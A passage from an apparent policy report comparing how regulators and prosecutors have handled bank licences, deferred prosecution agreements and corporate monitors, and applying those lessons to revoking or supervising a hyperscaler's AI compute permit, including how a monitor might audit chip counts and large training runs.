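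Prosecutors then stayed away from the calls for several weeks. On 7 November Attorney General Eric Holder joined a meeting with HSBC's executives at which the department offered a DPA. The department meant the offer to be non-negotiable and set a deadline a week later, but HSBC negotiated for almost another month and won changes. Under the first draft, executives with a failing compliance score would lose their whole bonus for the year. The final version applied this penalty only to senior executives and made it possible rather than automatic.

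Shasky's section had proposed a plea to Bank Secrecy Act offences, for which a charter hearing is optional, so the Comptroller could have declined to hold one after the conviction. The proceeding that alarmed British officials might never have taken place, and HSBC might have kept its charter even if it had. BNP Paribas pleaded guilty in a sanctions case two years later and stayed in business, so a conviction does not necessarily destroy a global bank.

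American officials had little evidence of how much damage a prosecution would do. David Cohen, a Treasury under-secretary, told senators in March 2013 that the Justice Department had asked for guidance but Treasury could not offer a meaningful assessment. The gravest warnings in the emails came from HSBC's home government, which had its own reasons to protect the bank. A regulator deciding whether to revoke a hyperscaler's permit could have the same difficulty, because the hyperscaler would know far more about which customers could manage without it.

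Holder told the Senate in March 2013 that some financial institutions had become so large that they were difficult to prosecute. At a hearing the next day, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked how many billions a bank had to launder for drug lords before regulators would consider shutting it down. In May Holder told a House committee that his remark had been "misconstrued" and that "banks are not too big to jail". He promised that the department would bring any case it could prove beyond a reasonable doubt.

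The committee's Republican staff conclude that Holder misled Congress and that the Justice Department spared HSBC because it feared the consequences. The emails support the second claim fairly well. The money-laundering section thought a guilty plea was justified, senior officials asked about the consequences, and the department then settled for less. But the emails are Treasury's, so they record what its officials heard from the Justice Department and do not contain Holder's own reasons.

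### New York threatens Standard Chartered

While federal officials debated HSBC in private, a state regulator publicly threatened another British bank, Standard Chartered, which had a New York branch under a state licence. In the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Order Pursuant to Banking Law § 39* (2012), issued on 6 August, Superintendent Benjamin Lawsky accused the bank of hiding about 60,000 payments for Iranian clients, worth at least $250 billion. He ordered it to explain at a hearing on 15 August why it should keep its licence and why he should not suspend its dollar clearing (completing dollar payments between banks) before any formal revocation hearing.

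The branch cleared about $190 billion a day for its international clients, so losing the licence would have cut many of them off from their usual access to dollars. Investors took the threat seriously. The bank's shares fell by as much as 25% the next day and closed 16.5% lower in London, a loss of $9.1 billion in market value (Associated Press, 2012).

Standard Chartered (2012) strongly rejected the regulator's account. The bank said that less than $14 million in payments had broken US law, according to Steptoe's *Standard Chartered Bank Settles Sanctions Allegations With New York Regulators*. The two sides' figures differed so much because, until November 2008, US rules allowed some Iranian payments that passed through the United States between non-Iranian foreign banks. Lawsky complained that Standard Chartered had removed the Iranian names, so its New York branch could not check which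 payments qualified.

Standard Chartered and Lawsky settled on 14 August, the day before the hearing. Standard Chartered (2012) disclosed the terms to the Hong Kong stock exchange. The bank agreed that the conduct involved at least $250 billion of transactions. It also agreed to pay $340 million, about 7% of its 2011 profit, and to accept a monitor for at least two years. Lawsky adjourned the hearing, and the bank kept its licence.

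Standard Chartered settled within eight days, which is good evidence that threatening a licence can force a quick settlement, and weaker evidence that Lawsky would have revoked it. The bank would have had less reason to settle so quickly if it had been certain he would back down, but it may also have settled because the accusation itself was doing damage. Its market value had fallen in one day by almost 27 times the eventual penalty, and every week of uncertainty gave clients a reason to clear their dollars elsewhere.

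Lawsky was also better placed than a federal official to make the threat, because he was responsible for the branch, while the Treasury and the Federal Reserve had to worry about the world's financial system and relations with Britain. His action also put pressure on the federal agencies. On 24 August a Treasury lawyer wrote that they were rushing to finish the HSBC case with "almost alarming speed", apparently to keep New York from beating them again. If either of two regulators can withdraw a company's permit, the company has to worry about the one that is less afraid of the consequences.

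In December 2012 the bank paid another $327 million to federal and New York authorities. Then the monitor found errors in the system meant to flag risky transactions. New York State Department of Financial Services' *NYDFS Announces Standard Chartered Bank To Suspend Dollar Clearing For High-Risk Clients* (2014) describes the measures Lawsky imposed in August 2014. The bank had to pay $300 million, keep its monitor for two more years, stop clearing dollars for high-risk business clients of its Hong Kong subsidiary, and get permission before opening dollar accounts for new customers in New York.

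The Hong Kong suspension was to last until the monitor approved the repaired system, and the bank could not avoid it by moving those clients to another branch. Lawsky left the New York branch open in 2012 but stopped part of its business two years later. The 2014 findings also show the limits of the earlier threat, since the bank had nearly lost its licence and had a monitor on its premises, yet still failed to build controls that worked.

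Standard Chartered settled again in April 2019, for $1.1 billion, of which $947 million went to American agencies. The criminal part of the case concerned about 9,500 Iran-related transactions worth some $240 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Standard Chartered Bank Admits to Illegally Processing Transactions*. These took place between 2007 and 2011, before Lawsky's threat, so they are not evidence that the bank ignored it. The department extended the bank's deferred prosecution agreement by two years. By then Standard Chartered had paid about $2.1 billion over seven years and still had its New York licence.

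### TD Bank's two guilty pleas

TD Bank, the American arm of Canada's Toronto-Dominion, is the tenth-largest bank in the United States. It had more than 1,100 branches and over 10 million customers when prosecutors charged it in October 2024. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank US Holding Company* (2024) sets out the charges against its holding company.

The bank's automatic monitoring covered only about 8% of its transactions by volume and left $18.3 trillion unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024. Executives knew the system was out of date but kept the compliance budget flat while the bank grew. Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts. One launderer, Da Ying Sze, sometimes deposited more than $1 million in cash in a day and bribed employees with gift cards worth over $57,000. Five other employees helped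 a second network send about $39 million to Colombia.

Unlike HSBC, TD Bank pleaded guilty. The Justice Department called it the first US bank to admit conspiring to commit money laundering. The conviction still did not trigger a charter hearing, because of how prosecutors divided the offences between two companies.

The chartered bank, TD Bank, N.A., admitted one count of conspiracy under 18 U.S.C. 371, the general federal conspiracy law. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2024) gives three aims of the conspiracy: to run an inadequate anti-money-laundering programme, to file inaccurate reports of cash transactions and to launder money. Section 93(d) lists all three crimes, under either title 18 or title 31, but the bank was convicted of conspiring to commit them under section 371, which section 93(d) does not list.

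The holding company pleaded guilty to two Bank Secrecy Act offences under title 31, which are on the optional list. But a holding company has no bank charter to lose, and section 93(d) applies only to national banks and the federally licensed branches and agencies of foreign banks.

| Company | Convicted under | Offence listed in section 93(d)? | Company covered by section 93(d)? |
|---|---|---|---|
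| TD Bank, N.A. | 18 U.S.C. 371 | No | Yes |
| TD Bank US Holding Company | 31 U.S.C. 5322 and 5324 | Yes, with an optional hearing | No |

If the bank itself had pleaded guilty to the holding company's offences, the Comptroller would have had to choose publicly whether to hold a hearing. Prosecutors could also have charged conspiracy under section 1956(h). A conviction on that charge would have forced a hearing, because it counts as a conviction under section 1956.

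One can reasonably infer that the prosecutors chose the charges to protect the charter, but they did not say so. Their stated reasons for the agreement include the possible consequences for employees, investors and customers, "most of whom played no role in the criminal conduct", but do not mention the charter. The charges also have explanations unrelated to the charter. A single conspiracy count let prosecutors cover three kinds of wrongdoing at once, and the holding company was responsible for overseeing the bank's anti-money-laundering programme.

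Rohit Chopra criticized the general practice while he was director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and a board member of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits. In *Statement of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra, Member, FDIC Board of Directors*, he describes plea agreements "designed to technically sidestep these automatic triggers", such as convicting a bank of conspiracy or convicting a holding company for its bank's misconduct. He does not name any bank, but the TD case combined both methods.

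Chopra proposed that the FDIC close these gaps by using its separate, existing power to end a bank's deposit insurance. It would start proceedings after any conviction related to money laundering, even if the offence was not on the 1992 lists, and could consider starting them when only the holding company had been convicted. The proceedings could end in a milder measure, such as a ban on opening new insured accounts. His proposal was a discussion draft that the FDIC had not adopted as policy.

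A hearing might have gone badly for TD on most of the five factors. Senior executives knew that the controls were weak. The U.S. Department of Justice wrote that parts of the programme "appeared adequate on paper" but had fundamental flaws. TD had cooperated, but prosecutors reduced its fine by only 20%, partly because it had not told them about a well-known gap in its monitoring. It had started to fix its controls but had not finished. In 2013 it had also paid $37.5 million over earlier failures. The fifth factor would have been its best defence, since forfeiture would have harmed communities along the whole East Coast.

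The holding company's fine was about $1.43 billion. The chartered bank forfeited $452 million, but its criminal fine was only $500,000. Civil penalties from the OCC, the Federal Reserve and FinCEN (the Treasury's financial-crime bureau) brought the total to about $3.1 billion.

A law on AI operating permits could easily repeat the weakness in section 93(d). Hyperscalers are groups of many companies, and the one that holds the permit may not be the one that signed the contract for an unlawful training run. If revocation required the permit holder to be convicted of a listed offense, prosecutors would in practice decide whether the regulator ever considered revocation. Legislators could avoid this by letting the regulator act on its own findings and by covering conspiracy and affiliated companies.

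### The limit on TD's growth

The OCC barred TD's two US banks from growing beyond the $434 billion in total assets they held on 30 September 2024. TD also needs the OCC's agreement to open branches or introduce new products. If TD misses the deadlines for fixing its controls, the OCC can make it reduce its assets by up to 7%, or about $30 billion, and can do so again for each further year it fails to comply.

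An asset cap reduces a bank's future profit without closing anyone's account. It may still affect customers, because a bank that cannot grow has to choose which loans to make. In response to its cap, TD planned to shrink its American assets by about 10%, partly by selling low-earning investments and loans, so that it could keep lending to its main customers.

The cap was still in force at the start of 2026, and TD expected work on its controls to continue into 2027. The OCC is not known to have ordered the further 7% reduction. That threat is more credible than the threat of charter forfeiture, because the OCC could carry it out and leave 93% of the bank's assets in place.

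### Singapore and the 1MDB banks

Singapore's regulator dealt with both large and small banks over the 1MDB scandal. According to American prosecutors, officials and their associates stole more than $4.5 billion from 1MDB, a Malaysian state investment fund. Much of the money passed through banks in Singapore.

In May 2016 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) announced that it would withdraw the licence of BSI Bank, the local subsidiary of a Swiss private bank. BSI was the first merchant bank that MAS had closed since 1984. In October MAS closed the Singapore branch of Falcon, another Swiss private bank. It fined the larger banks but let them keep operating.

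| Bank | Breaches found by MAS | Fine (Singapore dollars) | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSI | 41 | 13.3 million | Withdrawn |
| Falcon | 14 | 4.3 million | Withdrawn |
| Standard Chartered | 28 | 5.2 million | Kept |
| UBS | 13 | 1.3 million | Kept |
| DBS | 10 | 1.0 million | Kept |

Standard Chartered had twice as many breaches as Falcon and paid a larger fine, but it kept its licence while Falcon lost its own. DBS is Singapore's largest bank, with millions of customers, while BSI and Falcon managed money for a small number of wealthy people.

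The number of breaches is a crude measure of guilt, however, and on MAS's account the small banks lost their licences because they had behaved worse. MAS called BSI the worst case of control lapses and gross misconduct it had seen in Singapore's financial sector, and referred six of the bank's managers and staff to prosecutors. At Falcon it found improper conduct by senior managers in Singapore and at the Swiss head office. It said it had not found such pervasive weaknesses at the larger banks.

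That explanation fits Goldman Sachs less well. Goldman arranged $6.5 billion of bonds for 1MDB, and one of its senior bankers took part in bribing officials to win the work. In 2020 its Malaysian subsidiary pleaded guilty in the United States, and the parent signed a deferred prosecution agreement as part of a settlement worth more than $2.9 billion. The Singapore subsidiary paid $122 million, received a conditional warning from the police instead of a prosecution, and kept its licence.

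It also mattered that BSI's customers could move elsewhere. Another Swiss bank, EFG, had already agreed to buy BSI's parent, and MAS let BSI transfer its business to EFG's Singapore branch before the licence ended. Most clients could therefore keep a private banker and their investments, much as Riggs's customers could stay with PNC.

### Habib Bank and CIBanco

Habib Bank's case can be compared with Standard Chartered's because the same New York department handled both. Habib is Pakistan's largest bank and had run a branch in New York since 1978. In August 2017 the department accused it of serious failures in its controls, some of them after earlier orders to improve. Habib had kept a list of supposedly safe customers whose payments could skip screening. According to the department, at least $250 million of transactions went unscreened as a result, and the list included a known terrorist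 and an arms dealer.

The department called a hearing and sought a penalty of up to $630 million. Habib decided to leave, and in September it agreed to pay $225 million, more than half of its profit for the previous year, and to surrender its licence after an orderly closure. The department did not formally revoke the licence, but Habib gave it up while facing a hearing, whereas Standard Chartered settled and kept its licence.

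The department had accused Standard Chartered of hiding about a thousand times as much money as Habib, although many of those payments may have been lawful in themselves. But Habib's controls had drawn criticism since 2006, and the department had already made it sign an order in 2015. The two cases also came under different superintendents, Lawsky for Standard Chartered and Maria Vullo for Habib.

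CIBanco, a Mexican bank with about $7 billion in assets, failed after an American order that required no conviction. In June 2025 FinCEN named CIBanco, the bank Intercam and the brokerage Vector as money-laundering concerns connected with the opioid trade, and barred American financial institutions from transferring funds to or from them. It alleged that CIBanco had processed $2.1 million in payments to Chinese suppliers of drug ingredients, and that an employee had helped open an account to launder $10 million for a member of the Gulf cartel. CIBanco denied wrongdoing, and Mexico's government said the United States had shown it no proof.

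Mexican regulators took over CIBanco's management the day after the announcement. FinCEN postponed the ban twice, until 20 October, which gave customers time to move. On 10 October, ten days before the ban was due to take effect, Mexico revoked CIBanco's banking licence at the bank's own request, and the country's deposit insurer began to pay savers.

The sums that FinCEN cited were tiny compared with HSBC's $881 million. CIBanco's failure was also much easier to accept, particularly for the United States, since nearly all the customers who would suffer were in Mexico. FinCEN could leave Mexican regulators to deal with most of the harm.

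### Whether size explains the difference

These cases fit the prediction that regulators are more willing to withdraw a licence when fewer outsiders depend on it, but they do not prove it. The cases are few, they involve different laws and governments, and small banks that paid a fine and survived attract less attention than those that closed. A small bank can also keep its charter, as Broadway did in 2002.

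Worse conduct by the small banks explains some of the difference in outcomes, especially in Singapore. It does not explain why HSBC's American bank kept its charter after cartels laundered $881 million through it, or why Goldman kept its Singapore licence. If Lawsky's account of Standard Chartered was right, its senior managers approved the deception, and misconduct of that kind counted heavily against Falcon.

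Weaker cooperation also explains only part of the difference. MAS thought that Falcon's managers had failed to understand its requirements even after the scandal broke, and Habib had disappointed its regulators for more than a decade. But Standard Chartered kept its licence even though it publicly rejected New York's accusations and by 2014 had failed to make the fixes it had promised. TD also kept its licence, though it had withheld important information from prosecutors.

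Regulators have closed at least one large bank. BCCI operated in about 70 countries when they shut it in July 1991, and the closure hurt many innocent customers, including a Scottish island council that lost about £23 million. But BCCI was insolvent and had been hiding its losses. Its customers would probably have lost money anyway, so closing it added less harm than closing a healthy bank would have. A hyperscaler that broke AI licensing rules would most likely be solvent and running normally, as HSBC was.

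Habib's case also shows that a company's size in the regulator's own territory is what matters. Closing Habib at home would have been a national crisis for Pakistan, but New York could manage without the bank's branch there. A government might likewise be willing to revoke a hyperscaler's local permit if few of its own banks and hospitals used that provider, although the company would have little to lose there.

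## Deferred prosecution and monitors as substitutes for revocation

HSBC and Standard Chartered both signed deferred prosecution agreements, accepted outside monitors and kept their licences. Prosecutors could offer a hyperscaler the same terms without interrupting service to the hospitals and banks that use its machines. Such an agreement replaces an immediate conviction with the threat of a later one, so it restrains the company only if the company thinks prosecutors would carry out that threat.

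### How a deferred prosecution agreement works

In the United States, a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA) usually goes through these steps:

1. Prosecutors file charges in a federal court and ask the judge to suspend the deadline for a trial.
2. The company admits a written statement of facts and promises not to contradict it in public.
3. It pays a penalty, and sometimes compensation to victims.
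4. It promises to reform its controls, help with related investigations and report any new crimes it finds.
5. The agreement runs for a fixed term, while prosecutors or a monitor follow the reforms.
6. If the company keeps to the terms, prosecutors ask the court to dismiss the charges. If they decide that it has broken them, they can take it to trial and use the admitted facts as evidence.

Prosecutors could win a conviction fairly easily if the company breached its deferred prosecution agreement, because it has already confessed and has normally given up the right to object that the charges came too late. But a conviction in the third year would harm customers as much as one in the first, so prosecutors who held back at the start have much the same reason to hold back again.

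A non-prosecution agreement (NPA) has terms similar to those of a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA), but prosecutors file no charges, so the deal never comes before a judge. *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update* (2026), from Gibson Dunn, a law firm that defends companies, counts eight DPAs and six NPAs among the 74 corporate criminal cases that the Justice Department publicly resolved in 2025. The 2025 deals with a fixed term had an average term of about 28 months, down from 33 months the year before.

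American judges have little power over a DPA, but in Britain a judge must find that the agreement is in the interests of justice and that its terms are fair. In 2017, the judge Brian Leveson approved a DPA for Rolls-Royce over decades of bribery, even though he wrote that if such a company escaped prosecution, it was hard to see which company would ever face it.

### Arthur Andersen and the fear of conviction

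Prosecutors turned to deferred prosecution agreements partly because of Arthur Andersen, once one of the world's five largest accounting firms. In March 2002 they charged it with obstructing justice because its staff had destroyed documents about Enron, a client whose accounting fraud had just come to light. A jury convicted the firm in June. Securities and Exchange Commission rules barred convicted accounting firms from auditing public companies, so Andersen agreed to stop by the end of August. It had employed about 28,000 people in the United States. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the jury had received faulty instructions, but by then little of the firm remained.

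Arthur Andersen's collapse is weaker evidence than it seems for the conclusion, reached by many prosecutors and defence lawyers, that a conviction could destroy any large company. Many clients left before the verdict, and some before the charges, because they did not want Enron's auditor vouching for their accounts. Losing its permission to audit finally put the firm out of business, and most companies do not depend on a permission of that kind. A hyperscaler would resemble Andersen only if its operating permit depended on a clean criminal record.

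In *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (2013), Gabriel Markoff tested the wider belief that a criminal conviction destroys a company. He used law professor Brandon Garrett's database of corporate convictions to follow 54 publicly traded companies convicted in American courts between 2001 and 2010, and found that none failed because of the conviction.

Markoff found zero failures in 54 cases, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 5%. The sample may also be biased, because prosecutors could have given deferred prosecution agreements to the companies they thought most fragile and convicted the sturdier ones. The result is good evidence that large companies usually survive a conviction, but much weaker evidence about a company that would lose its licence as a result.

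Prosecutors now seem less afraid of convicting large companies than they were in the decade after Andersen. According to Gibson Dunn, all eight cases since 2022 with criminal penalties and related settlements of $1 billion or more, including TD Bank's, have involved a guilty plea. Legislators who wanted to punish a hyperscaler without endangering its customers could therefore allow an ordinary conviction and keep the permit decision separate. Prosecutors would then not need a DPA to protect hospitals.

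### Who controls a monitor

A monitor is an outsider who checks whether a company is carrying out its promised reforms. Prosecutors can require one as part of a deferred prosecution agreement, a non-prosecution agreement or a guilty plea. The Justice Department's Criminal Division follows the rules in *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters*, which its then head issued in May 2025 (Galeotti, 2025).

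The company nominates three to five candidates for monitor within 20 business days of signing the agreement and says which one it prefers. Prosecutors interview them and recommend one to a standing committee of senior officials, which includes an ethics officer. The head of the division then reviews the committee's choice, and the deputy attorney general's office must approve it. The parties try to finish the process within 60 business days.

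The company pays for the monitor. Galeotti's rules cap the monitor's hourly rates and require prosecutors to approve a cost estimate before each phase of the work. They also require the government, the company and the monitor to meet at least twice a year. Costs can still be high. The mining and trading company Glencore paid $142 million for two monitors in 2023 and 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Weighs Getting Rid of a Punishment That Companies Despise*.

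The monitor normally tests the company's controls independently and sends each report to the company and the government at the same time. The company must adopt the monitor's recommendations unless it persuades prosecutors otherwise. Many agreements let prosecutors extend the term if the work is unfinished, or end it early. Standard Chartered's 2012 agreement, for example, lasted until 2021 after several extensions.

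Many monitors are lawyers, but they do not act as the company's lawyer. Winston Taylor's *Building Trust From Day One* (2026), a law firm's guide to monitoring, warns that attorney–client privilege does not protect what a company tells its monitor. Companies tend to resist a monitor's questions about the original crime because they fear the government will reopen the case.

### What HSBC's monitor found

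HSBC's monitor, the former New York prosecutor Michael Cherkasky, started work in July 2013 and delivered a report of about 1,000 pages in January 2015. Its main findings became public in a summary that prosecutors filed in court that April. Cherkasky found that HSBC had made progress, but too slowly, and that its compliance technology was still poor. Some managers in its American investment bank had fought internal auditors over unfavourable findings. A year later HSBC told investors that Cherkasky had found cases of potential financial crime and had significant concerns about the pace of reform.

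Hubert Moore, an HSBC mortgage customer in Pennsylvania, wrote to the court in 2015 asking to see the monitor's report. Judge John Gleeson ordered its release with parts blacked out. HSBC and the Justice Department appealed, arguing that employees would be less frank with a monitor if his reports became public, and that criminals could use the report to find the bank's weak points. In July 2017 an appeals court sided with them. It held that a judge has no general power to supervise a deferred prosecution agreement, so the report was not a court record that the public had a right to read.

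Prosecutors had the charges against HSBC dismissed in December 2017, when the five-year agreement ended. The bank had by then hired thousands of compliance staff, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement was due to the monitor. Leaked documents that journalists published in 2020 show that HSBC moved millions of dollars for an investment fraud in 2013 and 2014, after learning of the allegations. HSBC replied that it had met its legal duty to report suspicious activity.

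In January 2018, about a month after the dismissal, HSBC signed another DPA and paid $101.5 million because its traders had cheated two currency clients. HSBC kept its licences, which shows that a large company can go from one DPA to the next without losing them. The trades do not prove that the monitor failed, because they took place in 2010 and 2011, before the first agreement.

### Boeing breaks its agreement

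Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in 2018 and in Ethiopia in 2019, killing 346 people. In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the Federal Aviation Administration about the plane's flight-control software, but they deferred the case for three years and did not require a monitor. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, of which about $1.8 billion was compensation for airlines and only $243.6 million was a criminal penalty.

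On 5 January 2024, two days before the term of Boeing's deferred prosecution agreement (DPA) ended, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. In May the Justice Department found that Boeing had breached the DPA by failing to build an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. In July Boeing agreed to plead guilty, pay another $243.6 million and accept a monitor for three years. Relatives of those killed in the earlier 737 MAX crashes objected that this was far too lenient.

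Judge Reed O'Connor rejected Boeing's plea agreement in December 2024 because it brought diversity considerations into the choice of monitor and gave the court too small a role in that choice. Boeing and the Justice Department then had to renegotiate or go to trial. In May 2025, under a new administration, they settled on a non-prosecution agreement in which Boeing promised more than $1.1 billion in penalties, compensation and spending on safety and compliance. The department argued that the deal guaranteed these benefits and avoided the risk of losing at trial. O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025. He disagreed that dismissal served the public interest but thought the law left him no real power to refuse.

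Boeing also avoided the monitor. It got an "independent compliance consultant", whose terms Gibson Dunn compare with the monitorships at Glencore, the defence company Raytheon and TD Bank:

| | Boeing's consultant | A typical recent monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Boeing selects, with the department's approval | The department selects from the company's candidates |
| Term | Two years | Three years |
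| Testing | Observes Boeing's own tests | Usually runs separate tests |
| Reports | Written with Boeing's input | Written by the monitor and sent to both sides |
| Recommendations | Boeing can decline if it gives a reason | The company must adopt them unless the department agrees otherwise |

Boeing's case is the closest of these to a hyperscaler's. Boeing is one of two large makers of passenger jets, the Pentagon buys its aircraft, and a conviction could have put its government contracts at risk. Prosecutors declared a breach, which they rarely do, and had a signed confession. Eighteen months later, Boeing had no conviction and lighter supervision than it had accepted in its plea agreement. This was partly because the judge rejected that agreement, which would have given Boeing a conviction and a monitor.

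### Repeat offenders and broken agreements

Lisa Monaco, then deputy attorney general, said in 2021 that between 10% and 20% of significant corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled with the Justice Department before. This is probably the best official figure, but it measures the share of settlements that involved repeat offenders, not the share of companies that offended again. It also excludes undetected crimes. A bank with 200,000 employees is more likely to settle twice than a firm with 50, even if its staff are equally honest.

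Nobody publishes a complete list of breached agreements. The known cases are few beside the hundreds of DPAs and NPAs that prosecutors have signed since 2000:

- Aibel, a Norwegian oil-services group, pleaded guilty in 2008 after failing to meet the terms of its 2007 DPA.
- UBS lost the protection of a 2012 NPA over interest-rate manipulation when prosecutors investigated its currency trading. It pleaded guilty in 2015 and paid $203 million.
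- Ericsson, the Swedish telecoms company, had withheld information from prosecutors after signing a DPA over bribery. It pleaded guilty in 2023 and paid about $207 million.
- Boeing breached its agreement and avoided conviction.

In other cases the Justice Department extended the supervision. In 2022 it told Deutsche Bank that the bank had broken its deferred prosecution agreement by reporting an internal complaint too late, and it kept the monitor in place for longer.

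Prosecutors do sometimes win a conviction against a company that breaks its agreement. But a company considering a breach can see that UBS and Ericsson paid sums they could easily afford and kept operating. If the hypothetical hyperscaler could gain $10 billion from a second unlawful training run, a guilty plea and a penalty of a few hundred million dollars would not deter it.

### ZTE loses its suppliers for three months

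The United States has carried out a much heavier threat against a company that broke a settlement. ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, pleaded guilty in March 2017 to sending American technology to Iran and obstructing the investigation. It agreed to penalties of up to $1.19 billion. The Commerce Department also imposed a seven-year ban on supplying ZTE with American goods, but suspended it as long as the company kept its promises, which included disciplining the employees involved. ZTE told the department that it had disciplined them, but it had paid 35 of them their full bonuses.

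The department activated the ban in April 2018. ZTE, which had about 75,000 employees, depended on American chips and software, and within a month it announced that its main operations had stopped. The African phone company MTN, which had ZTE equipment in its networks, began assessing contingency plans.

In May President Trump, who was negotiating with China over trade, wrote that too many Chinese jobs were at stake and promised to get ZTE back into business. In June the Commerce Department agreed to replace the ban with other penalties. ZTE had to pay $1 billion, replace its board and senior managers, and put another $400 million in escrow, which it would forfeit after a further violation. It also had to pay for a compliance team that the department would choose and that would report to the department for ten years. The department lifted the ban on 13 July, once the $400 million was in place.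 The Senate voted to restore the ban, but the final law omitted that provision.

The suspended ban failed to deter ZTE, which lied to the department even though the ban could close the company. ZTE's managers may have thought that the department would never activate the ban, or that it would not find out about the bonuses. But the department did activate the ban, which a regulator in the two-step game supposedly would not do, and it did so over false statements about bonuses rather than a new shipment to Iran.

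But the government lifted its ban on ZTE in less than three months, once a trade negotiation depended on it. Any company that watched this would now expect a very expensive interruption followed by a settlement. That is still a serious penalty. ZTE lost about 7 billion yuan (roughly $1 billion) in 2018, mostly because of the fine, after earning 4.6 billion yuan the year before.

The American regulator reversed course even though most of the people who stood to lose were in China, and it had less reason to worry about them than about American hospitals. The pressure to reverse an order against an American hyperscaler would be stronger and would probably start before the order took effect.

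A ban on supplies would also do less immediate harm to a cloud company than it did to ZTE, which had to stop operating because it could not build phones without parts. A hyperscaler cut off from new chips could go on serving its existing customers, so the regulator could keep the ban in place for much longer than the three months ZTE's lasted.

The terms that replaced the ban may be a more useful model. The department could have collected the $400 million already in escrow without winning a new case, and taking the money would not have stopped any phone network. A compute regulator could ask a hyperscaler for a similar deposit, though the invented company's would have to be tens of billions of dollars.

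### The retreat from monitors

The Justice Department has become much less willing to impose monitors. Under Galeotti's memorandum, prosecutors have to consider four things before they ask for one:

1. how likely the company is to commit a similar crime that significantly affects American interests
2. whether another regulator already supervises it well enough
3. how good its compliance programme is by the time of the settlement
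4. whether it can test and update that programme without outside help

The second factor would count against appointing a monitor for a hyperscaler if the country had a competent AI regulator. But it could count in favour of one if the company had committed crimes under that regulator's supervision, because prosecutors should give weight to that record.

On the same day, Galeotti (2025), in *Focus, Fairness, and Efficiency in the Fight Against White-Collar Crime*, told prosecutors to review existing agreements and consider ending them early. According to Gibson Dunn, the Criminal Division then ended the DPAs of ABB, Honeywell and Stericycle months early and released the chemicals company Albemarle from its NPA more than a year early. It ended the monitorship at NatWest Markets in September 2025.

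Both of Glencore's monitorships had ended by then, each with 15 months left to run, according to Hughes Hubbard's *Month in a Minute* (2025). The Department of Justice's *Government’s Notice Concerning Defendant’s Monitor* (2025) ended one of them in March, citing only the government's "sole discretion".

Gibson Dunn found no new monitor in any Criminal Division settlement in 2025. Winston Taylor counts one, in a unit of the division's Fraud Section, and expects the number to stay very low. The Justice Department has kept some older monitors. It decided to retain TD Bank's monitor and extended monitoring of the military landlord Balfour Beatty Communities to June 2026, according to Tiger Brokers' *Binance Nears Agreement to Exit US Justice Department Compliance Oversight*.

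In March 2026 the department extended much of this approach to all its criminal cases. A company that reports its own crime and cooperates fully will not get a monitor and may avoid charges altogether (Debevoise, *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*, 2026). A second tier of companies that fall short of the full requirements will also avoid a monitor and have their fines cut by 50–75%, according to Paul Weiss. When Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche announced the plan for a single policy, he named the overuse of monitors as one of the problems it should solve (Mayer Brown, 2026).

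These rules do give a company a reason to come forward, and a hyperscaler that reported an unlawful training run at once might deserve the leniency. But one that hides the run can still get a monitor, at least in theory. It would also have to consider how much enforcement there is. By October 2026 the administration had dropped or reversed 205 corporate enforcement cases, by the campaign group Public Citizen's count (Jaeger (2026), in *Trump administration has dropped or reversed 205 corporate enforcement cases*).

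Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, shows how uncertain supervision can become during a monitorship. It accepted monitors in November 2023 as part of settlements over sanctions and money laundering. In early 2026 news reports alleged large new flows to Iran-linked accounts, and in April Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to the acting attorney general with concerns about the exchange's controls (Blumenthal, 2026). He also asked what had become of the monitors (Fortune, 2026). Binance says its compliance programme is rigorous. In May the Treasury asked it for records and interviews with employees, according to Bloomberg Government's *Binance Says Treasury Sent Letter Over Monitorship of Exchange* (2026).

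A compute regulator would not need the Justice Department to impose a monitor. New York's financial regulator put its own monitor into Standard Chartered, and the Commerce Department chose ZTE's compliance team. Legislators could let the body that issues operating permits require a provider to accept a monitor or compliance team that it chooses as a condition of keeping its permit.

### A monitor inside a compute operator

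A monitor at a hyperscaler would start with the chips, whereas a monitor at a bank mostly examines payments and customer files. The monitor would compare purchase and delivery records with the serial numbers in the racks, and visit some sites at short notice. Electricity use would provide a rough check on the chip count. A server with eight H100 chips draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so a hall whose servers draw 50 megawatts could hold about 40,000 of these chips. If the operator's inventory listed only 20,000, the monitor would ask the operator to explain the difference.

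Next come the allocations of large clusters, most of which the monitor could read from the operator's billing and scheduling records. Suppose three customers each rent 4,000 H100s for 30 days. At a realistic 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, each customer could carry out

4,000 × (4 × 10^14) × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 4 × 10^24 operations

None of the three accounts comes near a threshold of 10^25 on its own. But if one developer controls all three, the total is about 1.2 × 10^25 and the developer needed an AI licence. The monitor would therefore have to check who controls each large account and whether data moved between the clusters during the run. A good monitor might also try to open an account through a shell company to see whether anyone at the operator noticed.

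The monitor would have to apply the same checks to the operator's own training runs. A company such as Google has no invoices for this work, so the monitor would need internal schedules showing which team used which cluster.

Most of this information doesn't show what customers' programs do, and the monitor could avoid hospitals' and banks' data entirely. A government could limit the monitor's access to AI chips and to accounts above a certain size. The arrangement becomes difficult when the records suggest a violation that only the customer's code or data can confirm or rule out. AI developers would worry about their trade secrets, especially since a monitor's papers are not legally privileged. A European company might object to having its account searched by an outsider who reports to the US government.

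The HSBC ruling helps keep monitors' reports secret, so customers and foreign governments would have to take the regulator's word that the hyperscaler had reformed. A short public summary, like the one prosecutors filed in 2015, would give them some basis for judging that claim without revealing how to evade the checks.

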